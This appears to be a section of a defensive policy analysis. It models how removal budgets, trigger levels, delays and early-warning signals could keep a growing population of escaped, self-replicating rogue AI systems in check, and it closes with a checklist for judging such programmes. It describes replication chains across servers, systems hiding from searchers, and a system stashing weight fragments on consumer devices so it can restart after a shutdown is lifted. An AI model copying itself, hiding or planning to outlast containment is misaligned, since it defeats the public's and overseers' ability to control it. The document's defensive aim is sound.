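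The caseload therefore stays constant, and a programme that pays mainly per case can keep pace on a constant budget. But it has to find systems faster, because the average system survives for five months at h = 0.2 and only about nine days at h = 3.2. If the programme does this by scanning the same networks 16 times as often, the cost of scanning rises 16-fold. If it uses an automatic alarm that is cheap to run once built, the cost hardly rises.

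The objection therefore holds for programmes that automate their search, but not for those that rely on people looking through logs. It also holds only if defenders start early, because once the population is large they face a large caseload as well as a deadline.

### If r reaches a ceiling

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, growth per member, r, approaches a ceiling of (κ − μ)/τ as the success rate approaches 100%. If κ, μ and τ then stay the same, r stops rising, and so does the removal rate defenders need. If r is 0.1 per month today, h is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.6, keeping the same ratio of h to r eventually takes six times today's removal rate. Spending would have to rise to six times today's level if φ is 1, or 36 times if φ is 0.5, and could then stay there.

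A ceiling on r limits the total defenders must spend, but it doesn't slow r's growth before that point. If r doubles every eight months until it reaches the ceiling, defenders have about 21 months to raise all of that money.

Defenders also have to be able to remove systems fast enough to match r at its ceiling. The fastest chain in Palisade's tests took an average of 54 minutes per server. A population that always succeeded at that speed, with each system adding one more each time, would outgrow any defence that lets systems run longer than that on average. An investigation that involves phoning a hosting company is unlikely to be that quick. Against such a population, spending more on removal would stop helping before r reached its ceiling, and defenders would have to rely on prevention and automatic blocking.

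Their tools may stop improving at about the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a field approaches a performance ceiling, those with the best models lose much of their lead, and the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. For rogue AI, that would mean comparing the shortest time a system needs to add another with the shortest time defenders need to find and stop it.

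## Setting the budget by what is observed

Defenders can apply the keep-pace condition only if they know how fast r is rising. Governments usually know much less. They base the next budget on the incidents they see, reports from hosting companies and last year's budget.

Managers could keep the budget fixed, which works until the population's growth rate, r, reaches the removal rate, h. They could also raise the budget when incidents rise, or agree on a trigger level in advance and remove whatever they find above it.

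### A budget that follows incidents

Suppose defenders raise the removal rate h faster when more rogue systems are running. Let h grow at the rate σN, where σ measures how strongly the budget reacts, and let r grow at the rate ρ, which is ln 2 / D. The safety margin then changes according to

d ln(h/r)/dt = σN − ρ

The margin holds steady only when N = ρ/σ. If there are fewer systems, the budget grows too slowly, and r eventually overtakes h. If there are more, defenders add capacity faster than r rises, and the population eventually shrinks. The population therefore swings around ρ/σ. Like the keep-pace condition, this result is original, and nobody has tested it on a real programme.

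If r doubles every four months, it rises by 19% a month. Suppose that 100 running systems lead defenders to raise h by 19% a month too. The population then swings around 100. If r doubled every two months, the same rule would hold the population around 200, so defenders tolerate more rogue systems when improvement is faster.

In a numerical solution starting with 100 systems, r = 0.1 and h = 0.2 per month, the population falls to 34 by month 10 and climbs to nearly 290 in month 17. It then drops to 13 in month 22 and peaks near 390 in month 25. The swings widen because when r is higher, even a small proportional gap between h and r changes the population quickly. Over any period in which h/r returns to its starting value, the average population is exactly ρ/σ.

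Most budgets also shrink when there are no incidents. If h falls by 5% a month during those periods, the average population in this example rises from 100 to about 130. Even if AI models stopped improving, the population would hover around 30 instead of disappearing.

Malaria has often resurged after control programmes succeeded. In Sri Lanka, cases rose from 17 in 1963 to 440,644 in 1968, as Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) report in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*. Cases therefore doubled about every four months on average. They also cite a review of 75 resurgences worldwide between 1930 and 2000, which attributed most of them largely to weakened control programmes.

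### A trigger level

In *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management*, Hilker and Liz (2020) study a rule that removes everything above a threshold T and nothing below it. They point out that managers often end up with this rule without planning to, for instance because they cannot justify spending money on a pest until it is common enough.

Hilker and Liz prove that if T is below the carrying capacity K, the population settles at T wherever it starts. The proof assumes that managers know the population's size and can remove the whole surplus. If they can remove only C systems a month and T is far below K, they lose control when rT reaches C, after a time

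D × log2(C / (r_0 T))

With a trigger level T of 100, a removal capacity C of 100 a month, r_0 at 0.1 and D at four months, control lasts 13 months. Halving T adds four months, as does doubling C. A low trigger keeps staff always at work. In Hilker and Liz's simulations, managers had to remove animals in almost every season once T was below about 80% of K. But far below K, a lower trigger leaves fewer systems to multiply and therefore fewer to remove.

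Defenders also have to search more often as r rises. If they sweep once a month, 100 systems grow to about 110 between sweeps at r = 0.1, but to almost 500 at r = 1.6.

The rule's main weakness is that removal stops when the population is small. In the simulations, many populations survived under this rule but died out under a fixed quota or the removal of a large fixed share. That is useful for managing a fishery, but not for a defender who could eliminate the population. The difference is probably smaller for a rogue AI population, because the simulated animals overshoot their food supply and then crash, which makes them easier to wipe out.

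Random counting errors hardly affected the threshold rule in these simulations, even when they averaged 59% of the population. But if defenders consistently see only half of all systems, a trigger set at 100 takes effect at 200, and a budget that follows incidents also allows twice as many systems.

The timing of the count matters too. Hilker and Liz describe fruit fly experiments in which low thresholds seemed to have almost no effect on the average population. The experimenters had counted the flies just before each removal, after the survivors of the previous one had had time to multiply.

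### The cost of delay

A budget based on today's incidents may pay for staff who start work next year. Suppose defenders measure r and choose a removal rate that takes effect after a delay L. By then r will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D), so the removal rate must be at least that many times today's r.

| Delay L | D = 4 months | D = 7 months | D = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
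| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 | 4 |

With a 12-month delay and r doubling every four months, defenders need an eightfold margin at the start just to break even when the new staff arrive. A yearly budget needs an even larger margin because it also has to last until the end of the year. If the government uses data that are six months old when the budget year begins, the budget has to be large enough for the level r will reach 18 months after it was measured, which requires about a 23-fold margin.

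Defenders can plan for the r they expect instead of the r they measured, but then the plan depends on their estimate of D. If they expect a doubling every seven months and it takes four, they plan for a 3.3-fold rise over 12 months and get an eightfold one.

Cutting the delay to three months lowers the required margin from 8 to 1.7. A trigger level can help shorten the delay, provided the government approves the money and legal powers in advance. A budget that follows incidents starts the slow part of the process only after the incidents happen, and the delay also makes the budget swing more widely.

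### New escapes as a gauge

New rogue systems may keep escaping from laboratories and companies. If m of them escape each month and h exceeds r, the population settles at

N = m / (h − r)

The next table assumes ten escapes a month, a removal rate of 0.4 per month and no ordinary losses.

| Gap h − r (per month) | Systems running | Typical random variation | New escapes as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
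| 0.3 | 33 | ±7 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100 | ±20 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 500 | ±100 | 5% |

This is probably the most useful warning sign, because the population rises while defenders are still in control. In a closed population with a rising r, by contrast, numbers are lowest when defenders lose control.

N could also rise because more systems are escaping, so defenders have to count escapes separately from the systems added by those already loose. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between imported malaria cases and the short chains of local infection that follow them. Counting the two separately also gives an estimate of the control reproduction number, R_c. In a steady population, R_c equals 1 minus the share of new members that came from outside, so if a quarter of new systems are escapes, R_c is 0.75.

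The population adjusts slowly, however, taking roughly 1/(h − r), which is about three months in the first row of the table and 50 months in the last. Suppose r starts at 0.1 and doubles every four months. Defenders lose control at month 8, but by then the population has risen only from 33 to 58. About 30% of new systems are still escapes, so estimating R_c from that share gives 0.7 when the true value is 1.

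Defenders can correct for this by subtracting the population's monthly growth from the escapes:

h − r = (m − monthly growth in N) / N

At month 7 of the example, there are 50 systems and the population is growing by about seven a month. The corrected gap is (10 − 7)/50 = 0.06, close to the true value. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.2.

### Survival time and late finds

Defenders can also watch how long each system lasts. Call a system late if it outlasts one doubling time of the unremoved population. By the survival rule, no more than half may be late. At constant rates and with no ordinary losses, the share of late systems is

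2^(−h/r)

This share is about 6% when h is four times r, 25% when h is twice r, and 50% when h equals r. As r rises, a survival time that used to be safe becomes too long. A programme whose average survival time has not changed in a year may therefore have lost much of its safety margin.

Defenders have to group systems by when they started, not by when they were caught. In a shrinking closed population, few systems are new, so most of those caught in any month are old. With r = 0.1 and h = 0.4 per month, the average system lasts 2.5 months, but once the mix of ages has settled, those caught in a given month are ten months old on average.

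### Fluctuations as an alarm

Some warning signs come from how a population fluctuates rather than from its size. Suppose 50 extra systems suddenly join a population held down by steady removal. If h exceeds r by 0.3 per month, half of the surplus is gone after about two months. If the gap is 0.02, that takes almost three years. Ecologists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". It makes each count more like the one before (higher autocorrelation) and makes the counts vary more widely (higher variance).

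*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) draws on several fields to suggest that signals of an approaching transition may exist in many kinds of system, from ecosystems to financial markets. These signals would be most useful to defenders when removal works poorly on a small population, because the low level at which removal holds the population steady can then disappear after rising only slightly.

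The best evidence in favour comes from studies of a lake and of malaria. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The malaria case resembles fixed removal effort against a rising growth rate. Harris and colleagues studied monthly cases on two Kenyan tea plantations where workers received the drug chloroquine. The parasite gradually became resistant, and in April 1993 cases rose to two and a half times the previous record. Nine of ten statistics increased beforehand, as the theory predicts. The evidence for rising autocorrelation strengthened sharply about two years before the jump in cases, but the rise in variance became statistically significant only four months before it.

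This result is weaker than it looks. Harris and colleagues judged significance by comparing the real series with versions in which the months were shuffled. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, had already criticised this kind of test because shuffling destroys the natural correlation between consecutive measurements, so an ordinary series can look unusual by comparison.

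Boettiger and Hastings also measured how often the alarm fails. They fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching collapse to each of three data sets: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of past climate. They then generated 500 series from each model and checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two sets of series.

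| Data | Collapses caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 81% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 93% |

In the last two rows, the alarm does no better than chance at the stricter setting. Fitting the two models directly to the data worked better, catching 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses with 5% false alarms. These are all best-case figures, because the simulated collapses were exactly the kind the alarm should detect.

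Later tests with controls were also discouraging. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) regularly added infected animals to eight populations of water fleas. They kept four populations too cold for the parasite to spread and slowly warmed the other four until an epidemic began. The warning signals appeared almost as often in the cold populations as in the warmed ones.

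O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested early warning signals on records from nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. One machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the series without a transition. The methods performed poorly partly because few of the sudden changes in these lakes were of the type the theory describes.

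The speed of a rogue AI population would add to these problems. Harris and colleagues calculated their statistics over 40-month windows. If r doubled every four months, it would rise about a thousandfold within one window. They also estimate that such tests need counts over tens to hundreds of infection generations. If each rogue system lasted a week, 100 generations would take almost two years, or nearly six doublings of r.

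Rising variance might be a reason to look more closely, but a programme shouldn't rely on it. Where new systems keep escaping, the population's size gives much of the same information and is easier to read.

### What hidden systems do to each measure

All these measures depend on what defenders find. The count is too low when systems hide, but its trend is still informative as long as the hidden share stays constant.

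Estimating R_c from the share of new systems that are escapes can give a figure that is too low, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose there are 40 new systems, of which ten are escapes and 30 were added by escaped systems. Developers report all ten escapes, but defenders find only ten of the 30 added systems. Escapes then make up half of the known new systems, so R_c appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

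The share of late systems and the survival times both look better than they are because they leave out the systems that nobody finds. Planting test systems can show how many the searchers miss.

Imperfect reporting may distort fluctuations less. *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O’Dea and colleagues, 2018) found that most signals can still predict an epidemic when the case reports contain errors. Harris and colleagues expect under-reporting to distort autocorrelation more than variance if control measures work by shortening infections, which is also how removal works. But *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* warns that the theory assumes counts of current infections, while health services often record people who have been treated and are no longer infectious. Similarly, a list of systems that defenders have shut down counts systems that are no longer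 active.

### Lifting emergency measures

If the warning comes too late, a government may have to cut network connections or shut down data centres. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for such emergencies. One of its scenarios is a hard-to-eradicate swarm of replicating agents, none of them very capable, spread across cloud services and household devices.

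The framework separates containment, which stops the systems from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which eliminates them. Containment works by denying them computing power, networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralisation "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". Surviving systems can resume operating, and some may have prepared for this. For example, a system could hide pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the restrictions end.

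Containment lowers r only while it lasts. If a shutdown reduces 1,000 systems to ten and the population then grows at a rate of 0.4 per month, it is back at 1,000 within a year. That assumes r returns to its old value, but r may be higher if better models have appeared in the meantime. If D, the doubling time of r, is four months, r would be four times its earlier level after an eight-month shutdown.

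Keeping the restrictions in place indefinitely would prevent a return, but Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely unless the damage is nearly existential. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted safe mode and keeping them in it until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Verifying this requires a way to detect rogue systems, which his framework does not cover. There is also no evidence yet on how well the framework's measures would work, because the catastrophic incidents it addresses have not happened.

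For less severe cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents, and escalation that officials authorise step by step against systems that actively resist. Circuit breakers avoid most of the delay in the table above, and he thinks governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. Authorising each step takes time, and r may keep rising during it.

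### A checklist for judging a programme

1. Does the budget aim at the r that defenders expect when the money takes effect? If it is based on today's r, the margin should exceed 2^(L/D), where L runs to the end of the budget period.
2. If spending follows incidents, how many running systems would it take to raise h as fast as r is rising? The programme will tolerate about that many on average.
3. Does a minimum budget keep searchers at work when they find nothing?
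4. If there is a trigger level, can staff remove r × T systems a month at next year's r, and do they sweep often enough?
5. Do defenders count new escapes separately from the systems that those escapes add? If the population rises while escapes stay constant, the gap between h and r is shrinking.
6. Of the systems that started in a given period, what share outlasted one doubling time? More than 25% means that h is less than twice r.
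7. How many planted test systems do searchers miss, and is that number rising?
8. Before officials lift emergency measures, who verifies that no working or dormant copies remain? And will h exceed r on the day the measures end?
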